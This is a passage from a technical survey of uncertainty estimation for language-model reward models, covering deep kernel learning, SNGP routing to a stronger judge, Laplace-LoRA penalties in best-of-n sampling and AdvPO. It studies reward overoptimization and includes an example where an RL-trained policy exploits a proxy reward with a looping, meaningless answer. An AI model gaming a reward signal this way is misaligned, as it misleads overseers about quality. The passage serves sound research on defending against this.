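A linear head on a frozen backbone can use only what the embeddings already represent, which is why *RewardUQ* got its best results from backbones that were already reward models. Deep kernel learning trains the backbone and the Gaussian process together, so the embeddings that the kernel compares are also learned from the labels. This can improve the predictions, but it makes the variance harder to trust, because the variance depends on distances between embeddings, which training can change.

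### Overfitting with a learned kernel

The original form of deep kernel learning treats every network weight as a kernel setting, like the length scale, and chooses all the settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Maximizing the marginal likelihood usually prevents overfitting when there are only a few settings. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk showed in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) that it can cause overfitting when there are thousands.

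Write the covariance of the labels, K + σ²I, as sC, where s is an overall scale that training can adjust. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

−RᵀC⁻¹R/(2s) − (n/2) log s − ½ log det C.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives RᵀC⁻¹R/s = n, so at the optimum the first term, which measures how well the model fits the labels, equals −n/2 for every kernel. Any further gain has to come from a smaller determinant, which shrinks when the inputs are strongly correlated. For two inputs with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, the determinant falls from 1.21 to 0.23 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.99. A network with enough weights can raise almost all the correlations while still fitting the labels.

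Ober and colleagues observed this on a toy problem with 200 data points and one input. The learned kernel gave nearly every pair of points a correlation close to 1, and the fitted curve was more jagged than that of an ordinary neural network with the same layers. They then trained a network to predict people's ages from photographs. Doubling the number of photographs per training step from 100 to 200 reduced the random noise in training and raised the approximate marginal likelihood. The average error on new photographs fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 in standardized units, but the uncertainty estimates became much worse, lowering the log likelihood of the true ages from −4.7 to −10.4.

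A Bayesian treatment of the network's weights fixed the toy problem and greatly improved the results on photographs. But it requires many samples of the whole network, which would take a lot of memory and computation with 8 billion weights.

### Feature collapse

The marginal likelihood depends only on the training data, so the network can place unfamiliar inputs anywhere, including on top of the training embeddings. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this overlap feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their two-dimensional example, the training data form two clusters, and an unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, moving a point that was far from both clusters into one of them.

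No kernel can correct this afterwards. In the earlier one-label example, an unfamiliar response would have a variance of 0.09 instead of almost 1 if the network mapped it to the labeled embedding.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers. One deep kernel method, using an unconstrained network trained on CIFAR-10, gave the unfamiliar image the higher uncertainty 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 95.9% with a network constrained to preserve distances. A second method improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. Both classified the familiar images well, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse.

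### Joint training for chemical reactions

Later work with language models was more encouraging. In *GOLLuM*, Ranković and Schwaller (2025) trained a language model and a Gaussian process together to search for high-yield chemical reactions. The language model embeds a written description of each reaction, and a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel predicts the yield from the embedding. Training maximizes the marginal likelihood by adjusting the kernel, a small projection layer and low-rank adapters inside the language model.

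The main test used 3,955 reactions with known yields, divided among five products. Each search started from ten reactions with poor yields and measured 50 more, one at a time. Searches using fixed embeddings from the language model T5 found 24% of the reactions in the top 5%. Searches using joint training found 43%, compared with 38% for a Gaussian process on a specialized chemical fingerprint. Across 19 chemistry benchmarks, joint training ranked first on half and second on the rest.

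Ranković and Schwaller attribute the gain to a change in the embeddings. Training moved reactions with similar yields closer together and those with different yields farther apart, so yield varied more smoothly across the embedding space. Among fixed embeddings, the ratio of the fitted length scale to the average distance between reactions had a correlation of 0.92 with search success.

The same freedom causes feature collapse, but it does less harm in the chemistry search. Every candidate combines the same few dozen ingredients, so no input is radically unfamiliar. The search also measures the true yield of each reaction it selects, which corrects overconfident predictions. A reward model used in reinforcement learning has neither advantage, so success in chemistry is weak evidence that jointly trained variances would be reliable for reward models.

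### Spectral normalization

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The model reads a prompt and two responses as one sequence and predicts the difference in reward, because comparisons cannot determine the score of a single response. They used the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes in full. SNGP trains with the ordinary classification loss, so it has no determinant term that pushes embeddings together. Training with that loss can still discard differences between inputs that do not help predict the labels, and spectral normalization is meant to limit this.

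Transformers consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(z) to its input z. If g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, the distance between the two outputs, z + g(z), is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the original distance. After L blocks, at least (1 − α)^L of the original distance remains. With α = 0.1 and 32 blocks, this minimum is about 3%. With α = 1, it is zero, because a block with g(z) = −z maps every input to the same point.

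Spectral normalization controls α by limiting each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, it estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit.

Xu and colleagues normalize only one linear layer, in the last of the model's 32 blocks, and set the limit to 1. This cannot guarantee that the model preserves distances. The earlier blocks can map different texts to identical internal states, which the last block cannot separate. Even within the last block, the guaranteed minimum distance can be zero when the limit is 1.

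Standard practice doesn't provide a guarantee either. The settings in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, normalize all residual blocks of an image network, but their limit of 6 is far above the range where the lower bound is useful. A strict limit would keep every block close to copying its input, so the network couldn't learn much.

It is also unclear what distance a text model should preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which may not be the right measure for complex data. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" alters one word of a response, while a harmless paraphrase may alter nearly all of them.

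The missing guarantee may matter little in practice. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) trained the same residual image network with and without spectral normalization. For a standard classifier, the score for separating CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers was 94.1% with spectral normalization and 94.5% without it. The residual connections, which transformers also have, may be mainly responsible for this separation. Xu and colleagues' comparison of familiar and unfamiliar pairs gives some evidence on whether the same is true of an 8-billion-parameter language model.

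### Random cosine features

SNGP uses random features to approximate the RBF kernel, which has no exact precision matrix of finite size. Let h be the backbone's embedding of a pair of responses. Each of the 4,096 features is

φⱼ(h) = √(2/4096) cos(wⱼᵀh + bⱼ),

where the entries of wⱼ are random draws from a standard Gaussian and bⱼ is a random angle. Both stay fixed during training.

To see why this works, multiply the same feature for two embeddings h and h′. Since 2 cos(u) cos(v) = cos(u − v) + cos(u + v), the product is

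[cos(wⱼᵀ(h − h′)) + cos(wⱼᵀ(h + h′) + 2bⱼ)]/4096.

The second cosine averages to zero because bⱼ is random. In the first, wⱼᵀ(h − h′) is a Gaussian variable with variance ‖h − h′‖², and the average cosine of such a variable is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Adding up all the features gives

φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) ≈ exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

which is an RBF kernel with length scale 1. For two unrelated pairs, whose true kernel value is close to zero, the typical error is about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

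Before any correction for uncertainty, the predicted reward difference is g = φᵀβ. This is a Bayesian linear head on cosine features, so its precision matrix has 4,096 rows regardless of the training set's size.

Because the number of features is finite, more training data can shrink the uncertainty even for inputs unlike any in the training set. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on 1,000 and on a million points from the same distribution. In a gap without any training data, the uncertainty was wide with 1,000 points but had almost disappeared with a million. Suppose that the features of n training examples spread evenly over all 4,096 directions and every predicted probability is 0.5. Each direction then gains a precision of 0.25n/4096. With a million examples, the variance is about 0.016 for every input, including unfamiliar ones. An exact RBF kernel would keep its prior variance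 for unfamiliar inputs.

### The final pass and the scaled logit

Xu and colleagues trained on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human judgments. Each comparison appeared in both orders, so that the model would not learn to favor the first response. After two passes that updated the whole backbone and β, they froze the weights and made a third pass to compute

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

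with τ = 0.001. The subscripted Σ on the right denotes a sum. This is the Laplace approximation for a linear head, including the factors p(1 − p) that *RewardUQ* omits. It counts each human judgment twice, once in each order, which makes the variance somewhat too small.

For a new pair, the model divides g by

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), with λ = 10.

Suppose that g = 2 for two pairs, which would mean an 88% preference for the first response if there were no uncertainty.

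| Pair | Variance φᵀΣφ | u | g/u | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | 0.044 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 84% |
| Far from the training data | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 66% |

The division never reverses a preference. It moves the probability toward 50%, and by more when the variance is larger.

With λ = π/8, or about 0.39, this formula approximates the average of the logistic function over the Gaussian uncertainty in g. Xu and colleagues' value is 25 times larger, so their probabilities are closer to 0.5 than the calculated variance alone would justify. The choice of λ hardly affects which pairs count as most uncertain, because u always rises with the variance.

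### Uncertainty inside and outside the training data

The Gaussian process layer had little effect on accuracy compared with an ordinary linear head on the same backbone. It scored 79.3% versus 80.1% on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, 87.3% versus 87.7% on RewardBench, and 68.0% versus 68.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content regardless of style.

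The model was more often wrong on pairs with higher uncertainty. Xu and colleagues reported at a conference that the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These correlations are modest, but each outcome is either right or wrong, so even a good uncertainty estimate could not predict outcomes perfectly.

The uncertainty u was also higher on average on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2's training and validation pairs, as it should be if u measures unfamiliarity. The differences were small, with all the averages between 1.2 and 1.4. More than half of the benchmark pairs had u below 1.30, and only about 2% exceeded 1.45.

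These values are far below the possible maximum. The published settings give a pair with no relevant training data a variance of about 1,000 and a u of about 100. Even with a prior variance of 1, the maximum u would be 3.3. By the model's measure, nearly all benchmark pairs are therefore close to its training data. The results don't show whether the pairs really are similar to that data or whether training gave unlike texts similar embeddings. In either case, a developer cannot interpret u on an absolute scale and has to choose a threshold from the observed values.

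### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use the variance to decide when to send a pair of responses to a judge, DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before choosing the better response. The judge is more accurate than the preference model but much slower. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge's choice replaces the preference model's prediction. The baseline sends the same number of pairs to the judge but picks them at random. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over each benchmark's categories.

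| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

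On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of the pairs achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from sending every pair. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share achieved 43% of the improvement from sending every pair in that benchmark.

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time when pairs are chosen by uncertainty than when they are chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty is still more accurate when the total time is equal. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, sending 26.7% by uncertainty took 2,200 seconds and gave 76.6%. Random routing would reach about 74.8% in that time, based on interpolation between its nearest runs.

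Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though. A preference model is also more likely to be wrong when it predicts a small reward difference, and a router could select those pairs without calculating any variance. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge helps less with such pairs because annotators may disagree about them. The comparison with random routing doesn't test this argument, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process layer adds to the information already in the logit.

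Many errors also remained among the pairs to which the model assigned low variance. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the preference model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on this part to 65.3%, still well below the judge's own 78.9%. A bias toward elaborate style in the training comparisons could cause such errors even when the variance is low.

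Tests on data with known uncertainty show a similar limitation. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 17 methods on numerical datasets where the true uncertainty could be calculated. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. But most methods tracked the uncertainty due to limited data better than the total expected error, because they missed systematic bias in their predictions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that SNGP leaves out the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have reached.

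### Effect on reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues then used the router while training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO on 19,456 prompts. The language model wrote four responses to each prompt, forming six pairs. The reward differences that RLOO averages came from either the preference model or the judge. The judge's verdict counted as a difference of 2 or −2, or 0 for a tie.

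The next table shows win rates in percent against older GPT-4 models on two tests of open-ended questions. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | Share of pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Preference model only | None | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.3 |
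| | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| Random pairs to judge | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 |

Routing by uncertainty did better than random routing in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction, so none of the differences is convincing on its own. On MT-Bench, a third test, random routing scored slightly higher at the smallest number of calls and lower at the other two. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from the preference model alone, without the judge.

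The judge's fixed values may also affect these results. The preference model shrinks its predicted reward difference when u is large, but if the router sends the pair to the judge, the difference becomes 2 or −2. The most uncertain pairs can therefore have an unusually strong influence on the update. This helps if the judge is right, but a random router gives the same strong influence to judgments on easy pairs, which may partly explain why random routing sometimes did worse than no routing.

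Every run that used the preference model divided g by u, so the experiment measures the value of the router but not of the more cautious predictions. The preference model's weights and covariance also stay fixed throughout, so it doesn't learn from the judge's verdicts. If the language model learns to write a new kind of response, the router has to keep sending such responses to the judge. Xu and colleagues suggest using the verdicts as new training data, which would make the routing a form of active learning.

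## Bayesian inference over adapter weights in best-of-n sampling

The variance of a Bayesian linear head leaves out uncertainty about the layers below it. Linearized Laplace extends the variance formula to weights anywhere in the network. Researchers at the University of Bristol used it to build a reward model that lowers the scores of responses whose rewards are uncertain in best-of-n sampling.

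### A linear model in the gradients

Let θ be the weights that training adjusts and θ̂ their fitted values. Let g(x, y) be the gradient of the reward at θ̂, a vector that gives the rate at which the reward changes with each weight. For weights close to θ̂,

r(x, y) ≈ r̂(x, y) + g(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ̂),

where r̂ is the ordinary score. The right side is linear in the weights, and g takes the place of the embedding. If only the head's weights can vary, g is the embedding φ, and the model is the linear head again.

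The earlier formulas therefore carry over. For each comparison, z is now the gradient for the chosen response minus the gradient for the rejected one. The Laplace approximation again gives H = λI + Σp(1 − p)zzᵀ, and the variance of a new response's reward is

v = gᵀH⁻¹g.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives the method in this order, linearizing first and applying Laplace second.

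The linearized model is also a Gaussian process. If each weight has prior variance 1/λ, the prior covariance between two rewards is

k = g(x, y)ᵀg(x′, y′)/λ.

This is the tangent kernel. It is large if the same small changes to the weights would move both rewards in the same direction.

A network with two weights shows how the lower layer can add to the variance. Let r = w tanh(uz), where z is the input and the head weight w and lower weight u have fitted values 2 and 1. At z = 0.5 the gradient with respect to (w, u) is (0.46, 0.79), so with λ = 1 the prior variance is 0.21 + 0.62 = 0.83. A head-only method would include only the 0.21. At z = 3 the tanh curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is (1.00, 0.06) and the head accounts for almost all of the variance.

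*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explains why drawing weights from the Gaussian posterior and running the original network with each draw works badly. The formula for H omits the network's own second derivatives, which amounts to assuming that the network is linear in its weights. The resulting Gaussian can therefore include weights at which the real network behaves very differently from its linear approximation. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 80.9% of images correctly. Averaging the original network's predictions over weight draws reduced this to 21.7%, while the linearized network reached 81.4% with the same posterior.

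### Low-rank adapters and a manageable H

For a network with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer weights. It freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and C, so a layer with input a computes Wa + BCa. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries. With rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and C is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries.

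Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) apply linearized Laplace to these adapter weights in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* and call the method Laplace-LoRA. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 6 million adapter weights, so H would still have about 36 trillion entries. They make H manageable in three steps.

1. They give each adapter matrix its own block of H and ignore correlations between blocks. The block for C has 32,768 rows and about a billion entries.
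2. They approximate each block by two smaller matrices. At each token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. The Kronecker-factored approximation stores one matrix for the inputs and another for the output gradients, as if the two varied independently. For C, these matrices are 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8.
3. The larger matrix is as big as W, so they keep only its leading directions. Ten directions need 40,960 numbers.

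A generalization of the Sherman-Morrison formula then gives the variance without inverting a large matrix. Dropping directions in the third step removes precision, so it can only increase the variance. Ignoring correlations between layers can increase or decrease it. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022) warn in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the errors from such approximations are hard to measure. They instead approximate the tangent kernel with a small set of features.

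Immer and colleagues' results suggest that these errors can be substantial. On CIFAR-10, the Kronecker-factored version had a calibration error of 0.084, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.066. A Gaussian process with the tangent kernel had an error of 0.017, although it used only 3,200 training images. Immer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correlations between weights, which the kernel form keeps.

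### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Yang and colleagues first tested Laplace-LoRA on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the expected calibration error in percent. The last two columns are for a model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on other subjects.

| Method | Winogrande (small) | OpenBookQA | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 16.1 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
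| Ensemble of three | 24.7 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8 | 15.8 | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |

Including the adapters in all layers helped much more than using only the output layer, but the model remained badly overconfident on engineering and law, where a reliable variance would matter most. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which learns a distribution over the adapters during training, likewise found that methods applied after training work well for small shifts in the data, while its own calibration gains were largest under bigger shifts.

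Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that divides every score by one constant chosen on held-out data, achieved most of the same gain. On Winogrande it reduced the error from 30.8% to 12.8%, compared with 7.8% for Laplace-LoRA tuned on the same data, and on one other dataset it did better than Laplace-LoRA. Dividing all scores by a constant cannot change which response wins best-of-n, so good calibration on these tests is only weak evidence that the variance would help choose between responses.

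Laplace-LoRA increases training memory by 1% to 5% and, if H is computed once, training time by about 1%. Scoring adds more overhead because every new input requires a backward pass through the model to obtain its gradient, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

### Subtracting the uncertainty from the score

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, introduced Laplace-LoRA reward models. They train an ordinary reward model on comparisons, compute H afterward, and replace the score with one of two penalized scores:

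r̂ − k√v or r̂ − kv,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n sampling then returns the response with the highest penalized score. This is pessimistic best-of-n sampling, the reverse of the upper-confidence rules used for exploration. Coste and colleagues had already used a variance penalty with ensembles, where the variance came from disagreement between the members.

The table applies both penalties to four invented responses. Bold type marks the response that each rule selects.

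| Response | Score | Standard deviation | r̂ − √v | r̂ − v | r̂ − 10√v | r̂ − 10v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 0.0 | **1.6** |
| B | 2.6 | 0.5 | **2.1** | **2.35** | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| C | **3.0** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.56 | −9.0 | −11.4 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.19 | **0.2** | 1.1 |

Ordinary best-of-n selects C. With k = 1, both penalties select B, which scores slightly lower but is much less uncertain. With k = 10, the standard-deviation penalty selects D, the response with the lowest score, because D has the smallest standard deviation. The variance penalty selects A. Squaring a standard deviation below 1 makes it smaller, so the variance penalty with a large k distorts the choice less among responses whose scores are fairly certain.

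If all four responses had a standard deviation of 0.5, each penalty would lower every score by the same amount, and C would win for any k. The same happens if a bias in the training data inflates C's score without raising its variance.

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty makes sense because r̂ is not a true posterior mean. If it were, the response with the highest r̂ would have the highest expected quality, whatever its variance. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes the center of Laplace-LoRA's Gaussian as the maximum-likelihood weights, and Yang and colleagues trained their reward model without weight decay. The prior therefore affects the variance but does not pull extreme scores toward the average.

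One way to add the missing correction is to treat each score as a noisy measurement of quality with error variance v. If quality has prior mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate becomes r̂/(1 + v). This gives 1.92 for A, 2.08 for B, 1.23 for C and 1.19 for D, so B again has the highest estimate. For small v, the estimate is close to r̂ − r̂v, so among responses with similar scores the correction acts much like a variance penalty.

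Another advantage of the variance penalty is that uncertainty about s(x), the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined, does not change the choice if it is independent of the rest of the uncertainty. It then adds the same amount to each v, so the penalty lowers all the scores equally. The same uncertainty does distort the standard-deviation penalty, as in the earlier example.

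### Gold rewards as n grows

Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two responses to each training prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which was preferred. They then used LoRA to train the proxy reward model, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, on these preferences.

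For the test, the language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The pool of responses to one prompt is enough to calculate the expected result for every smaller n. With a pool of four and n = 2, for example, the top-ranked response wins in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two and the third in one.

The gold reward of the ordinary reward model's choices rose and then fell when n became large. Both penalties reduced this decline. The variance penalty did slightly better, particularly at smaller n, and held up better when Yang and colleagues raised k as high as 30. The gap between the ordinary and penalized scores widened as n grew, which suggests that a wider search found responses with larger variances. The paper plots these results as curves and does not summarize the gains in numbers.

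An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The combined method averages the members' scores and treats their errors as independent, so the average of m members, each with variance v, has variance v/m. This ignores disagreement between the members. Scores of 1, 5 and 9 would get the same penalty as three scores of 5 if the members' variances were the same. The members also learn from the same comparisons, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make v/m too small. A formula that included both disagreement and correlation might do better.

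Reinforcement learning can push a language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. In one run with an unpenalized reward model, the prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community, and the trained model answered with a long loop of phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". This answer scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that Laplace-LoRA also achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They give no curve, settings or numbers, so this result is much weaker evidence than the best-of-n experiments.

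### A penalty without a posterior

*From Curiosity to Caution*, the April 2026 paper whose reward model lost accuracy as n grew, also subtracts a penalty from the score but does not use a posterior. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, training it only on the language model's ordinary responses to GSM8K's training problems. Their method, caution, uses the squared prediction error as the penalty, which should be small on typical solutions to such problems and larger on unusual text.

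The Laplace variance penalty estimates how much the reward could change under other adapter weights that fit the comparisons, so it can be small for an unusual response if the unusual features hardly affect the reward. The prediction error penalty, caution, measures how unusual a response is, whether or not that affects its reward. The prediction error has no natural unit, so Yu and colleagues rescale it before combining it with the score. But caution needs no backward pass and no access to the comparisons that trained the reward model.

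The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K the combination gained 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also report that caution's peak accuracy of 82.6% is, in relative terms, 4.2% higher than the reward model's peak and 15.5% higher than its accuracy at n = 512.

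On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked better. The reward model was evidently misleading there, and the penalty only partly corrected for this. A developer without the correct answers would not know how to weight the reward model against the penalty.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a wrong solution that also lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Predicting the reward model's features worked better than predicting those of a random network, with 81.0% versus 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at the largest n and the best penalty weight. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but led to worse selections, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual text well.

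Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the learned reward is correct along a few directions of the embedding space and can be wrong only along the others. Under that assumption, a Bayesian linear head's variance could also help if its training comparisons covered the directions where the reward is correct.

The results do not show which penalty is better. The Laplace experiment used a 70-million-parameter reward model, open-ended instructions and gold scores, while the caution experiment used reasoning problems and correct answers. A fair test would apply both penalties to the same reward model and the same pool of responses.

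### Gold rewards and human preferences

The gold model defines the right answer exactly, so the experiment can show whether a penalty reduces the errors a small model makes when it learns from limited data. Epistemic variance should detect this kind of error.

The experiment cannot show whether people would prefer the selected responses. The gold model's preferences are consistent, while human annotators often disagree, and noisy labels would change both the fitted rewards and their variances. The gold model also supplies the labels and scores the selected responses. If it scores flattery highly, the proxy learns to do the same, and the experiment counts a flattering response as a success.

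The gold score is also least reliable on the most unusual responses, because the gold model learned from a limited set of human preferences. Its score for the winner among 12,500 responses may be an extrapolation. A penalty could therefore raise the gold reward by steering selection toward text that both models overrate. Checkable answers, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, avoid this problem but cover only questions with a known solution. For open-ended requests, a direct test would be to have people compare the responses chosen with and without the penalty at several values of n, without telling them which is which. Even a few hundred comparisons at the largest n could show whether the gain in gold reward corresponds to responses that people prefer.

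## Last-layer uncertainty in reinforcement learning against a reward model

Reinforcement learning scores every response the language model writes during training, and Laplace-LoRA would add a backward pass for each response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which avoids this extra pass by using only the reward model's last-layer embeddings to estimate uncertainty. AdvPO works with any trained reward model and computes each uncertainty in about d² operations.

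### A standard deviation built from single responses

AdvPO measures the uncertainty of a response's score by

u = √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over every response in the reward model's training data, chosen or rejected. If each response had a numeric label with noise variance 1, and the prior precision were λ, M would be the precision matrix A from linear regression and u would be the exact posterior standard deviation. A different noise variance would only change the scale of u.

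The labels are choices between two responses, though. For a pair with embeddings φ⁺ and φ⁻, let z be their difference and s their sum. Multiplying out gives

φ⁺φ⁺ᵀ + φ⁻φ⁻ᵀ = ½zzᵀ + ½ssᵀ.

The Laplace approximation gives the same comparison a precision of p(1 − p)zzᵀ, which is at most ¼zzᵀ. M therefore includes at least twice as much information about the difference between the two rewards, as well as information about their sum, which a comparison cannot provide. Using M amounts to assuming that annotators scored every response separately.

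Suppose the first entry of the embedding represents length and the second politeness. In each of 1,000 training pairs, both responses have length 1, and their politeness values are 0.1 and −0.1. With λ = 1 and tied predicted rewards, M = diag(2001, 21) and the Laplace precision matrix is H = diag(1, 11). The annotators never compared a long response with a short one, so H leaves the variance of the length weight at its prior value of 1, whereas M reduces it to 0.0005. If the language model then learned to write much longer answers, AdvPO would estimate very little uncertainty. Real pairs differ in length, so the error would be smaller, but it affects any feature that the two responses in a pair tend to share.

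### The bound on the reward error

Zhang and colleagues justify u with a theorem. It assumes an infinitely wide network whose tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. With probability 1 − δ, the true reward r* then satisfies

|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ) + constant,

where b depends on the training data and grows as δ shrinks.

The proof has two parts. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the true reward equals w*ᵀφ plus a bounded remainder, where w* is the ideal head. The fitted head ŵ lies close to w* in the sense that

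(ŵ − w*)ᵀM(ŵ − w*) ≤ b².

This inequality describes an ellipsoid that is narrow in the directions the training responses cover. Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it implies that the error of a score is at most b·u.

Nobody knows the constant for real networks, which have finite width. Zhang and colleagues drop it when they compare responses, because it is the same for every response. But the constant is only a bound on the error, and the error itself can be large for one response and small for another, so dropping the constant ignores the backbone's errors.

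The ellipsoid is also doubtful because its size comes from a result on generalized linear bandits, in which each outcome depends on the features of one item, whereas a choice depends on the features of two. In the example, adding any amount to the length weight changes no choice probability, so no number of comparisons could confine that weight to within 0.022b of its true value, as the ellipsoid requires. For a real model, the method therefore gives only a measure of how much a response differs from the training responses, with a multiplier that developers have to tune. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and chose the value that kept the uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

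### Training against the worst plausible weights

Subtracting a multiple of u from each score, as in pessimistic best-of-n, would be the simplest way to use it. AdvPO instead trains the language model against the least favorable head in the ellipsoid. Let g be the average embedding of the language model's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The objective is to maximize, over language models π, the smallest value of

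gᵀw − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

among all heads w with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b².

To find the worst head, write w = ŵ − v. The task is to make gᵀv as large as possible while vᵀMv ≤ b². At the maximum the gradients of the two expressions are parallel, so g = cMv for some number c, and v = M⁻¹g/c. Putting this into vᵀMv = b² gives c = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b. The worst head is therefore

ŵ − bM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the average lead over the references falls from gᵀŵ to gᵀŵ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). During training, each response gets the reward

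φᵀŵ − bφᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

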